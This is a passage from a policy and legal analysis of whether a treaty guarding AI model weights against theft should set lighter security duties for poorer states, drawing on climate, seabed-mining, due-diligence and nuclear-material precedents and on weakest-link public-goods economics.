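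A state that needs its own copy of a dangerous model still has a duty to guard it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a similar case, in which a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive. The hiker is right to break the window but still owes the owner for it. Shue argued similarly about development in *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (Mary Robinson Foundation – Climate Justice, 2015). He criticised rich countries for denying their historical responsibility, but he also rejected any "license to develop in any manner one pleases".

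The poorer states' complaint still has some force. In *After You* (1994), Shue stressed the size of the sacrifice that climate policy requires of the poor, who must settle for living standards far below those others have reached, and below what they could temporarily reach themselves. He thought the rich had to offer something substantial in exchange. A security standard so expensive that only rich countries could hold the most capable models would also require poorer countries to give something up, possibly for good. Assured access to those models would be a natural offer in return.

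### Bringing more states into the treaty

Unequal duties also have a practical rationale that has little to do with fairness. In *Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law*, a presentation to climate negotiators, Rajamani (2013) noted that fitting commitments to states' means and circumstances encourages them to join a treaty, and that a treaty works better when every state has joined. A state that accepts SL3 and admits inspectors may be safer than one that stays outside the treaty and does nothing. If those were the only options, the lighter duty would be the better choice.

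However, Rajamani also warned that favouring some states can drive others away. Lee (2015) recounts in *Rooting the Concept of Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in Established Principles* that the United States Senate resolved in 1997 not to approve any climate protocol that bound rich countries unless it also scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. Governments that had spent heavily on guarding their own sites might react the same way if others were exempted.

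Rajamani suggested that differentiation should stop when it begins to detract from the treaty's purpose or when the differences that justified it have disappeared. She added that people will disagree about when either has happened. The first limit would apply early in a treaty against the theft of model weights, because a thief needs only one copy. By contrast, a small country's extra emissions barely change the world total. Even in climate policy, though, Lee warned that a country with no limits on its emissions could become the main polluter.

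Some lawyers doubt that a treaty needs the principle. Lee cites Susan Biniaz, a lawyer at the US State Department, who argued that states do not agree on what it means or when it applies, and that it "breeds laziness in the negotiating process". She also pointed out that treaties had set different duties for different states without relying on it. The drafters of an AI treaty could do the same and specify who pays for what.

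### When the leading laboratories fall short

Poorer states could also object that the laboratories building the most dangerous models do not meet the standard themselves. The evidence largely supports this. RAND thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had promised roughly SL3 while others had made no such promise. Nor does a promise prove that a company has reached the level it promised.

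A treaty that required SL4 of a data centre in Nairobi while the developer in California guarded the original weights at SL3 would violate equal respect as Shue describes it. He argued that if one group can create problems and expect another to deal with them, the second group is in effect the servant of the first. In *After You*, he held that those with an unfair share of emissions should start cutting them immediately and at their own expense, with or without an international agreement. The equivalent for AI would be for the leading laboratories and their governments to improve their own security first, without waiting for a treaty.

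Stone quoted Farhana Yamin, who followed the climate negotiations closely and reported in 2002 that many of the poorest countries were holding back from targets until they saw whether richer countries met theirs. The same year, a delegate from Samoa complained of meeting after meeting in which one side said it could not act alone and the other said it could not accept obligations.

The objection excuses at most part of a poorer state's shortfall. Suppose the treaty requires SL4, the developer meets SL3 and a poorer state's site meets only SL2. Consistency may excuse the poorer state for missing SL4, since the developer has missed it too, but not for falling short of SL3. A fair rule might be that no site has to protect a model better than its developer does. This would reduce safety only slightly, because a thief who found another site better protected could steal the model from the developer.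 The excuse would also no longer apply once developers reached SL4.

Consistency could even work against poorer states that want their own models. If nobody can protect a model as well as its danger requires, the consistent conclusion may be that nobody should hold it yet. Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed something close to this for their most dangerous tier.

A treaty might avoid the argument by requiring SL4 of everyone and tacitly accepting that few would comply. Stone was inclined to count such an understanding as a form of differentiated responsibility. For weights, it would benefit only thieves, because a government that already claimed to meet SL4 would find it awkward to ask for help reaching it.

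## Testing whether a weak site can be made up for elsewhere

A lighter duty for poorer states would be easier to defend if richer states could make up for it. They can in climate policy, where a treaty may let one state emit an extra million tonnes of carbon dioxide as long as another cuts an extra million, because the effect on the climate depends on total emissions, wherever they occur. Whether the same trade works for model weights depends on how the security of individual sites combines into overall security.

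### Summation goods and weakest-link goods

Economists call something a public good if using it leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from benefiting. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a short article on the climate negotiations, gives national defence as a domestic example and climate protection and disease eradication as international ones. People who benefit from any of these goods are tempted to let others pay for them, but the temptation is stronger for some goods than for others.

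Climate protection is a summation good. If *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ are the states' efforts, the benefit to everyone is *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. For a weakest-link good, the benefit equals the smallest effort, or *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ). The second formula comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who restated it in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a correction to a paper he had published two years earlier.

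His example, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, was a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along a stretch of the coast. If the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so the extra height of the other dykes gives no protection.

*Why Cooperate?*, Barrett's book on global public goods, has separate chapters on goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states and goods that depend on the states that contribute least. A reviewer of the book points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate significantly, so the world can manage without their help. The world can't eradicate polio, however, without the help of every country that has it. The last endemic case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and *Resources* notes that the disease would still exist if nobody had isolated the patient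 and vaccinated the patient's contacts.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the distinction to computer systems, whose security depends on the work of many people. If security depends on total effort, it is best for whoever can do the work most cheaply to do all of it. If it depends on the weakest link, it is best for everyone to make the same effort, even if some find it more expensive. In his model the best common level depends on the average cost, so a high cost at one site is a reason to lower the level for everyone. Lowering it only at the expensive site would waste the others' extra spending, because a thief could target that site instead. He also found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of participants with differing costs grows, which would be a reason to keep few copies of the weights.

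The climate principle fits summation goods well. If Kenya emits an extra tonne this year, Germany can offset it by emitting one tonne less next year. A model theft can't be offset afterwards, so the only question is how far better security in Germany could have made up for a weak data centre in Kenya beforehand, by lowering the chance that anyone would steal the model at all.

### Five sites with the same weights

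Suppose five sites hold the same covered weights, and each has a 1% chance of a theft in any year. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published reliable yearly rates for thefts of this kind. Let *t*₁ to *t*₅ be the chances at the five sites. If the thefts are independent, meaning that an attack on one site makes an attack on another neither more nor less likely to succeed, the chance that a thief obtains the model from at least one of them is

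1 − (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂)(1 − *t*₃)(1 − *t*₄)(1 − *t*₅).

If each of the five sites has a 1% chance of theft a year, the joint chance is 4.9% a year. The table shows the joint chance when one site's chance rises to 20% and the others stay at 1%. It also covers a thief who can compare the sites and attacks only the weakest, for whom the joint chance is the highest of the five sites' chances.

| Situation | Independent thefts | Thief picks the weakest site |
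|---|---|---|
| All five sites at 1% | 4.9% | 1% |
| One site at 20%, four at 1% | 23.2% | 20% |
| One site at 20%, four with perfect security | 20% | 20% |
| Four sites at 1%, the fifth holds no copy | 3.9% | 1% |

Perfect security at four sites, which nobody can achieve at any price, would remove only about 3 of the 23 percentage points of risk. The risk would fall much more if the fifth site were as secure as the others, and slightly more still if it had no copy.

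The first column is not quite a weakest-link good in Hirshleifer's sense, though, because every site's security makes some difference, and the other sites can offset a small shortfall at one. If the fifth site's chance rises only from 1% to 2%, the total goes from 4.9% to 5.9%, and the other four can bring it back to 4.9% by cutting their own chances to about 0.75% each. They can't do this once the weak site's own chance passes 4.9%, because the total can never be lower than the chance at the worst site. So a lighter duty that raises a site's chance by a percentage point or so resembles a small state's emissions, which others can absorb, but one that raises it by 19 points does not.

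It is hard to say which of these a real treaty would face, because RAND's security levels don't specify a yearly chance of theft. Moving one site from SL4 to SL3 might raise that chance slightly if no intelligence service is interested in the site, and greatly if several are.

The assumption that thefts are independent is certainly wrong in detail, because the same group may attack several sites and a flaw in widely used software may open all of them at once. But it has little effect on how much risk the weak site adds. If thefts overlap completely, so that whoever can steal from a strong site can also steal from the weak one, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1% when all the sites are equally secure and 20% when one is weak. If two thefts never happen in the same year, the figures are 5% and 24%. The weak site adds 19 percentage points in both cases, compared with 18 if thefts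 are independent.

If a thief picks the weakest site, security is a pure weakest-link good, and further spending by the other four has no effect. This probably describes a patient intelligence service better. Varian also considered a deliberate attacker, and found that the outcome depends on how each side's cost of effort compares with what it has at stake. If protection is cheap for the defender relative to the loss, the defender does just enough to deter the attacker. Otherwise, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps trying. A poor state that hosts a model could easily be in this second situation, since guards are expensive relative to its budget and much of the damage from a theft may happen abroad.

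Lawyers worry about a form of this problem, safe havens, which are places where an activity moves to escape stricter rules elsewhere. In climate policy, Resources warns that if only a few countries cut emissions, industries that burn a lot of carbon are likely to shift production to the others. That shift reduces the value of the cuts, whereas one careless host of a widely copied model could cancel most of the value of guarding the other copies.

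### The self-interest case for assistance

The same arithmetic gives the better-protected states a self-interested reason to pay for securing the weak site, even if they feel no sympathy for the poorer state. If a theft at any site would cost them $10 billion in all, their expected loss with one site at 20% is about $2.3 billion a year. Bringing that site back to 1% lowers the joint chance by a little over 18 percentage points, which saves them about $1.8 billion a year. If full protection for one site costs $100 million a year, the illustrative figure used above for a small economy, they would gain roughly eighteen times what they spent.

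However, removing the copy would be worth even more to them, about $1.9 billion a year, and might cost them almost nothing. The difference between removal and help, about $96 million, is the risk that remains even at a site that meets the full standard. Out of pure self-interest, the other states should therefore help only if they benefit from the poorer state's use of its own copy, or if they cannot get the copy removed. Often they cannot. A foreign company can withdraw weights from a local data centre, and its home government may be able to order it to, but nobody abroad can easily withdraw a model that a domestic company trained or that a ministry already runs on its own machines. The argument for assistance is therefore strongest for these domestically controlled copies. It is weakest for copies that a foreign company keeps in a local data centre, where the company should pay anyway under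 the fairness argument.

A government in that position could also exploit it. If others value its security at $1.8 billion a year and the work costs $100 million, it might hold out for much more than the cost. It might even leave its site weak on purpose until others offered to pay.

In the example, the treaty could not credibly threaten to make the state with the weak site pay for the damage afterwards, because a $10 billion loss is half the yearly output of its $20 billion economy. Varian also found a problem that applies regardless of a state's wealth. Under strict liability, whoever suffers the loss is fully compensated and so loses the incentive to take care, but in a weakest-link system everybody's care matters. He concluded that a rule of due care works better, under which a court or treaty sets a standard for each party, and a party pays only if it falls below it and the system fails.

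Economic theory is fairly encouraging about whether states would give the help. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, modelled states that decide whether to join an agreement and then how much to contribute to a weakest-link good. When states differ and there are no payments between them, the state with the least to gain limits everyone to its own level, so cooperation fails even though it would help. With well-designed payments between members, an agreement that includes every state can be stable, and differences between states can make this easier. Each member receives at least what it would have had by leaving, plus a share of the agreement's overall gain. Bargaining power affects the size of the shares but not whether the agreement is stable.

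The history of smallpox eradication is less encouraging. According to the abstract of Barrett's *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), some countries could not eliminate the disease without outside help, and theory suggests that others should have given it readily. Yet financing proved difficult and the campaign nearly failed, although the worldwide benefits were more than 400 times the cost. The poorer countries where smallpox was endemic paid $200 million, about two-thirds of the total, while international donors paid $98 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. The United States, the largest single donor, recovers its investment every 26 days in savings on vaccination and health care.

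Sandler (2016) argues in *Strategic Aspects of Difficult Global Challenges* that when states have different means and one or more poor countries need support, the richer states often wait for each other to act. This could also happen in the five-site example. If the $1.8 billion gain falls equally on four states, each gains about $456 million and would come out ahead even if it paid the whole $100 million alone, but each would prefer that another state paid. If the gain falls equally on a hundred states, each gains only about $18 million, so none has a selfish reason to pay the full cost alone. The treaty's total benefit would be the same in both cases, but without an agreement on how to split the bill, the weak site could stay weak for years.

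### Equipment or money

If the others do help, they can send money or the security itself, such as hardware, trained staff and audits. A rich state's spending at home still can't make up for a weak site abroad, but what it spends on help in kind at the weak site counts in full, added to whatever the host spends there. Caparrós and Finus observe that gifts in kind basically turn a weakest-link good into a summation good.

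Whether equipment is better than money is still an open question. Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, studied two countries that first decide how much cash to send each other and then how much to contribute to the good in either country. According to Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, that study found that money can be the better choice for both countries when they are equally efficient at producing the good. Caparrós and Finus add that the case for money is stronger if the recipient can produce the good more cheaply than the donor. A poorer state can probably hire guards and put up fences for less than a foreign contractor would charge, but it probably has no such advantage in secure hardware or in specialists who have faced an intelligence service before.

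Lei and colleagues then tested the choice between money and aid in kind on 140 undergraduates in New Zealand in 2004 and 2005. Each pair of students represented a rich and a poor country, with 10 units of experimental money between them, and played 30 rounds. In each round they could send each other aid, then divided what they had between their own consumption and their own contribution to the shared good, whose level equalled the smaller of the two totals. Some pairs started with 6.25 and 3.75 units, and others with 8.25 and 1.75. In theory, both types of aid should have produced the same result in every version, but money did better when the partners were similar and aid in kind did better when they were very unequal. Given a choice, the rich players preferred to give in kind in both settings, though this was not always in their interest. All versions tended to produce too little of the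 shared good.

The experiment used students who had no weights to guard, so it is weak evidence about treaties. Lei and colleagues warned that it left out the complexities of international politics. The aid was also an unconditional gift, so a poor player who received cash could spend it on consumption.

Their theoretical model shows why that matters. In it, a country spends a fixed share of its income on the shared good, or less if its partner is spending less. A $20 billion economy that spent 0.1% of its income this way would put $20 million into guarding a site that needs $100 million. Donors would have to give it $80 billion in unrestricted cash, raising its income to $100 billion, to get it to spend the full amount. Hardware and staff worth $100 million would have the same effect on the site, even if the government responded by withdrawing its own $20 million, as the model predicts.

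A grant that the government may spend only on agreed measures would work much like equipment. It might also be easier to accept, because a host state may suspect that a donor's engineers would report to the donor's intelligence service. The company that owns the weights may have the same worry about the host's guards.

### Where the argument weakens

The case against a lighter duty depends on the assumptions in the example, and several of them will often be wrong.

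The sites may not hold equally dangerous models. If the fifth site keeps an older model whose theft would cost $500 million instead of $10 billion, raising its risk from 1% to 20% adds about $95 million a year to the expected loss. That is slightly less than the $100 million it costs to guard the site, so a lower standard would be sensible. The same would be true in a rich country, and a hazard-based duty already produces this result.

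Poorer states may also hold very few covered weights, although there appears to be no public register of copies. A state with no copy adds nothing to the joint risk and gains nothing today from a lighter duty. The lighter duty would help it only once it acquired covered weights, which is also when it would start to endanger others. A state without any could accept the full standard now with almost no burden, and negotiate for help in case it needs some later.

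Thieves may prefer to attack the leading laboratories because those have the newest models, the code and the people who know how to use them, while a local data centre has perhaps one finished model. If no capable thief ever tries the data centre, its yearly risk is low even if its security is poor. Nobody can check this preference against past thefts, because none have been publicly confirmed. The preference may also fade if the leading laboratories reach SL5, because a thief who has been attacking them will then have a strong reason to look for the same model elsewhere.

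Suppose the developer's own site has a 20% chance of theft, and the chance at a poorer state's site rises from 1% to 20%. A thief who attacks only the weakest site gains nothing, since the chance was already 20%. But if thefts at different sites are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 23.2% to 37.9%. The rule that no site has to protect a model better than its developer does is therefore safer against one thief who can choose any site than against several thieves who each target a different site.

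States can also limit the harm from a theft to some extent. Brooks objected to the island example that a nervous inhabitant could build a dyke around his whole plot, including the side facing his neighbour, and stay dry whatever the neighbour did. The equivalent for AI is to prepare for the misuse of a stolen model, for example by repairing vulnerable software in hospitals and power stations. Reducing the loss from a theft also reduces the value of preventing one. But separate protection is expensive. Brooks's square island with two owners needs five lengths of dyke if the first walls himself in and the second builds along his own shore, but only four if they cooperate. Poorer states are also likely to be the last to finish protecting themselves.

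The most serious limit is that open-weight models catch up with closed ones, which shortens the time gained by guarding a closed model's weights. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Epoch AI expected the gap to shrink rapidly. The 2024 estimate is too old to write into a treaty, so a drafter would want a current one.

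To illustrate the effect of the lag, suppose a theft costs $500 million for each month the thief has the model before the public, so that the $10 billion in the example corresponds to a lead of 20 months. A theft at a random moment in the lead then costs half the maximum on average. If the weak site always holds the newest model, bringing it back from 20% to 1% is worth about $46 million a year for every month of lag. That is about $1 billion a year with a lag of 22 months and about $230 million with a lag of 5 months, which still exceeds the $100 million cost of guarding the site. The full standard would stop being worth its cost if the lag fell to about two months.

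A short lag on general tests does not prove a short lag in dangerous abilities, however. The Centre for Future Generations cites Anthropic's Opus 4, which the company had flagged as potentially carrying a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an update in May 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks, but these didn't match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk, so the scores could not show whether R1 was just as dangerous. Guarding Opus 4 had already lost much of its point if R1 was as dangerous, but otherwise a treaty that relied on the benchmarks would have relaxed its rules too early.

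As with the older model, a short lag before published models catch up justifies relief for every holder of the weights, rich or poor. Once a published model matches a covered one in the abilities that made it dangerous, the drafters can take the covered model off the list everywhere. A short lag also weakens the poorer states' claim that they need secret models of their own, since their universities and ministries can download something nearly as good.

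A lighter duty for poorer states would be justified only under narrower conditions. The model would still have to deserve protection, and the shortfall would have to be small enough that other sites could offset it or that the saving exceeded the cost of the added risk. In the example, each additional percentage point in the yearly chance of theft at one site costs the others about $96 million, so a concession that saved the host $50 million a year would be worthwhile only if it raised that chance from 1% to no more than about 1.5%. Even then, the others would do better to pay for the missing protection if it cost them less than the added risk.

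## Checking how other treaties handle dangerous activities in poorer states

A thief needs only one weak site to steal model weights, so a treaty has little room to allow lower security in poorer states. Governments have faced similar choices when a poor country wanted to take part in an activity that could harm others. The closest precedent concerns deep-seabed mining, and one of the world's smallest states brought it about.

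### Nauru's question about the deep seabed

No state owns the seabed beyond national waters, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls "the Area". To mine there, a company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a sponsoring state, which must ensure that the company follows the rules. In 2008 Nauru, a Pacific island state, sponsored an application by Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. to explore for polymetallic nodules, lumps of metal-rich rock. Nauru explained in the International Seabed Authority's *Proposal to seek an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2010) that it, like many other developing states, did not yet have the technical and financial capacity to mine in international waters. It worried that its liability for the company might exceed its means.

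In May 2010 the Authority put three questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in *Case No. 17*. It asked what legal obligations a sponsor has in general, how far a sponsor is liable when its company breaks the rules, and what measures a sponsor must take to fulfil its responsibility.

In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the ITLOS Chamber answered that a sponsor must "exercise best possible efforts" to make its company obey the rules, but does not have to guarantee that it will. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, or due diligence. A sponsor is liable only for its own failures, so if it has adopted laws and administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance, it does not have to pay for damage that the company causes by breaking the rules.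 That dealt with much of Nauru's worry, since even a poor government can pass a law and supervise one company.

The Chamber then considered whether developing states should have preferential treatment as sponsors. The convention's preamble mentions their "special interests and needs", and Article 148 promotes their participation in seabed activities "as specifically provided for" in the relevant part of the convention. The Chamber read that phrase strictly. It found particular benefits for developing states, such as access to reserved mining areas, technology transfers and training, but no provision that reduced a sponsor's responsibilities or liability. It concluded that both "apply equally to all sponsoring States, whether developing or developed".

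The Chamber also gave a practical reason for equal treatment. If poorer sponsors had lighter duties, companies from rich states could set up subsidiaries in poor ones and obtain sponsorship there "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls". It warned that the spread of such sponsoring states "of convenience" would jeopardise the uniform application of the highest standards of environmental protection.

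An AI company could take advantage of a lighter duty more easily than a mining company. A mining company has to go where the nodules are, but an AI company can serve its customers from almost any country with enough electricity and chips. If a treaty required SL4 in rich states and SL3 in poor ones, the AI company could move a copy of its model to a poor state and spend less on security. The host might gain a few jobs, but most of the saving would go to the company.

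The Chamber did accept that precautionary requirements might be stricter for developed sponsors than for developing ones. The mining regulations required sponsors to apply the precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, under which states apply that approach "according to their capabilities". But the Chamber held that this allowance did not extend to the separate obligation to follow "best environmental practices".

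The same distinction could work for model weights. Precaution matters most when nobody has established whether a model is dangerous, and a state without the experts to test such models could reasonably be required to investigate them less. Best practice covers the known security measures for a model that everyone agrees is dangerous, and the seabed opinion would support requiring the same measures of every state.

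Even where capability counted, the Chamber considered a state's knowledge and technical capability in the relevant fields, not just its wealth. India, for example, is much poorer per person than Luxembourg but has far more cybersecurity specialists. Under the Chamber's test, India might have to take more precautions than a test based on income would require.

The Chamber added that developing states should receive necessary assistance, including training, so that they could take part in seabed mining on an equal footing. It also observed that the convention in effect reserved half of the proposed contract areas for the Authority and developing states. Poorer states therefore got access and a claim to help, but were not held to a lower standard when they sponsored mining. The Group of 77 asked for a similar arrangement on AI.

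### Care that depends on danger and on means

The International Law Commission, a UN expert body that drafts rules of international law, covered a wider range of activities in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. Article 3 requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent hazardous activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states, or at least to minimise the risk.

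In its commentary on that article, the International Law Commission said that the care a state must take depends on the danger involved, and that "ultrahazardous" activities require much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement. It included a low probability of disastrous harm among the risks that states must act on, and many people would describe the theft of a dangerous model as that kind of risk. It also accepted that a state with a well-developed economy and government owes a different degree of care from one that is "not so well placed". But a state cannot use its economic level to escape the obligation. The Commission expected every government to be vigilant, to use its infrastructure and to monitor hazardous activities on its territory.

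The International Law Commission strengthened this minimum slightly at a late stage. A June 2001 draft expected only "a minimal degree of vigilance" from states with fewer resources, while the final text expects "vigilance", which would make it harder for a government to argue that a token effort is enough. The draft would also have placed a greater burden of proof on the state where the activity takes place than on the states complaining about it. The final commentary on the article leaves this out, so the drafters of a treaty on model weights would have to decide who must prove that a site was properly supervised.

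The idea that a state's duty of care should depend on both the danger and the state's strength is much older than environmental law. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that attacked American merchant ships, and the United States demanded compensation. In the arbitration, the United States argued that a state's diligence should be proportionate to the importance of the matter and to the state's own "dignity and strength". Britain proposed the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. According to the Commission, the tribunal seemed persuaded by the American definition, and the tribunal criticised the British case for overlooking a state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. By the same reasoning, a government could not excuse a theft of weights by saying that its own law had required no better protection.

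The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, took a similar position in its climate opinion of July 2025. The opinion was unanimous, which the American Society of International Law notes was true of only four earlier advisory opinions in nearly 80 years. The court tied the care a state owes to its capabilities, but set limits on this argument. It held that states cannot be distinguished merely as developed or developing, because each state's own circumstances count. A state's obligations grow with its economy and capacity, and limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption" from due diligence.

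A fixed list of countries with lighter duties would therefore fit poorly with the court's reasoning. The 1992 climate convention relies on such lists, but a list written for AI in 2027 could soon be out of date. A state on it might acquire a national laboratory, a large data centre and hundreds of security specialists within a few years and still have the lighter duties.

The court did recognise one excuse that could matter a good deal for weights. If a state lacks the capacity to obtain and properly act on the relevant scientific information, including because it lacks resources, its failure to take preventive measures "may not constitute a lack of due diligence". A government with nobody able to test AI models might not know that a model in a local data centre was dangerous. But an international body or the developer could tell the government what the model can do, which would cost little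 compared with guarding the site, and the government could then no longer claim ignorance.

The court also expected states to use readily available technologies to address a risk, but said that a technology's cost may be a crucial factor in what one can reasonably expect of a state, depending on its capabilities. Under this test, a poor state would have little excuse for failing to install ordinary multi-factor login on its ministry's machines, but it might have a better one for lacking the specialised hardware that an SL5 site needs.

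Non-binding standards may also affect the outcome. The court counted recommended technical norms and practices among the current standards that help determine due diligence, and the Commission called accepted international standards a "necessary reference point". If RAND's levels or a successor became the accepted way to protect weights, a court might use them to judge a state's care even where no treaty required them. That would give poorer states a reason to help write technical standards as well as treaties.

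### A minimum for everyone

Equal duties for seabed sponsors and variable care for climate change mostly concern different parts of the duty, so they need not conflict. In the seabed case, the Chamber refused to exempt developing states from the general obligations that the convention places on every sponsor, but it did not hold that a small government must do everything a large one could. The International Court of Justice quoted the same tribunal's 2024 opinion on climate change, which expected more from states with greater means.

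The combined rule can be put in a formula, although none of these bodies did so. Let *h* be the danger of the model as before, *c* the capability of the state, and *D* the care the state must take in supervising whoever holds the weights. Then

*D*(*h*, *c*) ≥ *D*₀(*h*).

*D*₀ is the least that any state may do, however poor. It rises with the danger, while *D* rises with both the danger and the state's capability. For a mildly dangerous model, *D*₀ might be low, and a rich state might owe much more than a poor one. For an extremely dangerous model, *D*₀ would be high, so poverty could reduce a state's duty by less.

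The care a state must take, *D*, is separate from *L*, the security level of the site. Suppose a foreign company runs the same covered model in a rich state and in a poor one. The treaty could require SL4 at both sites. Each government would have to require SL4 by law, find out where copies of the model are, license and inspect the sites, and close any that fall short. The richer government might also have to warn the company about particular hacking groups, vet its staff and carry out mock attacks on its defences, because its security services are able to.

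The Commission divided the costs similarly. It expected operators to bear the costs of prevention to the extent that they are responsible for the operation, and the state to pay for administrative, financial and monitoring arrangements. Of the hypothetical $100 million a year for guarding a covered model, a foreign company would pay most, and the host state would pay for its regulator.

The division is weak where a government runs a covered model itself. The government is then both operator and supervisor, so it cannot pass the cost of SL4 to anyone else, and its own poverty becomes an argument about *L*. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, required adequate vigilance over both "public and private operators" in its August resolution on harm to areas beyond national jurisdiction. A ministry could therefore expect no exemption merely because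 the operator is the state.

At the top of the security scale, whether a site meets the standard may depend on help that only a capable government can give. Thiergart and colleagues left open the possibility that private companies cannot vet their staff well enough for SL5 without a government's help. If so, a host state whose security service cannot do the vetting will not have an SL5 site, even if it has done everything in its power. The state may have met its duty of care, but a spy among the staff could still copy the weights. A treaty would have to let another state or an international body do the vetting, or keep the most dangerous models away from such sites.

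Due diligence alone is also hard to apply in advance. McIntyre (2020), in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*, warns that the standard of conduct expected of states can be uncertain in practice. A small ministry would probably prefer a list of required measures to having a court decide later whether it did enough. The drafters could list at least the minimum measures in the treaty or in an annex that the parties can update.

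The 2001 articles also allow for activities that were already under way. In its June draft, the International Law Commission observed that requiring states to apply the articles to these activities immediately might be unreasonable, and that an operator might need a suitable period to comply with the authorisation requirement. The state could decide whether the activity continued in the meantime. This allowance does not depend on wealth. A company in California that already held covered weights could use it as easily as a ministry in Nairobi, and both copies would remain exposed while authorisation was pending.

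### Whether these rules already cover model weights

The precedents are more useful as models for a treaty than as proof that states already owe a duty to guard weights. The 2001 articles cover only activities whose physical consequences may harm another state. The Commission explained in its June draft that the harm must flow from the physical quality of the activity, "not from an intervening policy decision". It gave the example of a weapons stockpile, which entails a risk of disaster because it may explode by accident, but does not entail that anyone will use the weapons in war.

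On that reasoning, the articles probably don't cover the theft of a model. The weights cause harm only if a thief copies them and someone then uses them, for example to attack a hospital's computers, and both steps are human choices, like the use of weapons in war. A lawyer might answer that careless storage makes those choices possible, but the Commission's example counts against that argument.

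The *Alabama* case is a closer parallel to the theft of model weights because it concerned people who used one state's territory to prepare attacks on another. The *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 is also closer, because the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. That rule does not depend on physical consequences, but the word "knowingly" makes it weak against secret theft. The government of a country with a badly guarded data centre may not know that a foreign intelligence service is inside. The thief would also probably use the model from outside that country.

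Human rights law offers another route. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the right to life, read with the precautionary principle, already obliges states to regulate AI before any catastrophe occurs. The argument concerns possible human extinction, so it would apply to weight security only for models whose theft might plausibly contribute to that. It also would not settle whether a government should require SL3 or SL4, so a state that wanted a definite duty would still need to negotiate one.

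### Duties graded by hazard

Nuclear material is a better comparison than carbon dioxide because governments guard it mainly to prevent theft. The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979) sorts material into three categories by type and quantity, regardless of a state's income. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix M to Part 110* reproduces the version of these categories used in International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance. The main thresholds for material that has not been irradiated in a reactor are as follows.

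| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more in uranium-235 | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched above the natural level but below 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

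NRC (1987), which sets out the convention's transport requirements, lists special precautions for Category II and III material. Category I material needs the same precautions plus constant surveillance by escorts who can communicate closely with response forces. Three kilograms of plutonium therefore need escorts during transport in any country that has joined the convention, rich or poor.

A treaty on weights could categorize models by their dangerous abilities instead of by kilograms. A model that gives a skilled person modest help with a cyberattack might be in Category III, and one that could run a serious attack on its own might be in Category I. Each category would have a security level, making the level a function of the hazard, *L = f(h)*. The hazard would be much harder to measure than for plutonium, because two laboratories testing the same model may disagree about what it can do,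 while two laboratories weighing the same metal should get nearly the same answer. A better way of prompting the model may also reveal new abilities months later, so a treaty would need a way to move a model to a stricter category after the weights had reached a poorer state.

A state that divides four kilograms of plutonium equally among three distant stores puts each store in Category II, and a thief who robs one gets only a third of the plutonium. A company could similarly divide a model's file between sites. But a copy used to answer customers normally needs all its parts available to the same system, so a thief who controls that system might still get the whole model. The drafters should consider whether a thief could assemble the model, as well as how much of it one building holds.

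The convention also shows how a graded duty can leave a gap. The transport levels applied to material moving between countries, while the preamble only stressed the importance of protecting material in domestic use, storage and transport. In 2005 the parties agreed to extend the convention to domestic use and storage. A weight treaty that regulated transfers between states but barely covered storage would leave the same gap, even though most copies are in storage most of the time.

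Shipping keeps its standards uniform in another way. Shipowners can register their ships in states with lax supervision. Under the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), however, parties apply the convention's requirements to visiting ships from non-party states as far as necessary to ensure they receive "no more favourable treatment". A shipowner therefore cannot escape the rules in a party's port by registering the ship in a country that has not joined, rich or poor.

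Data centres don't call at ports as ships do, but they depend on developers for their models. The states where the leading developers are based could forbid those developers to place covered weights at any foreign site that fell short of the treaty's standard, including sites in states outside the treaty. The rule would cover a foreign company's local data centre, but not the domestically controlled copies. It would also give the states that control the supply of models a great deal of power, as a large port has over the ships that need it. Poorer states would have reason to insist that the same rule apply to sites in the developers' own countries.

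### The climate principle in the pandemic negotiations

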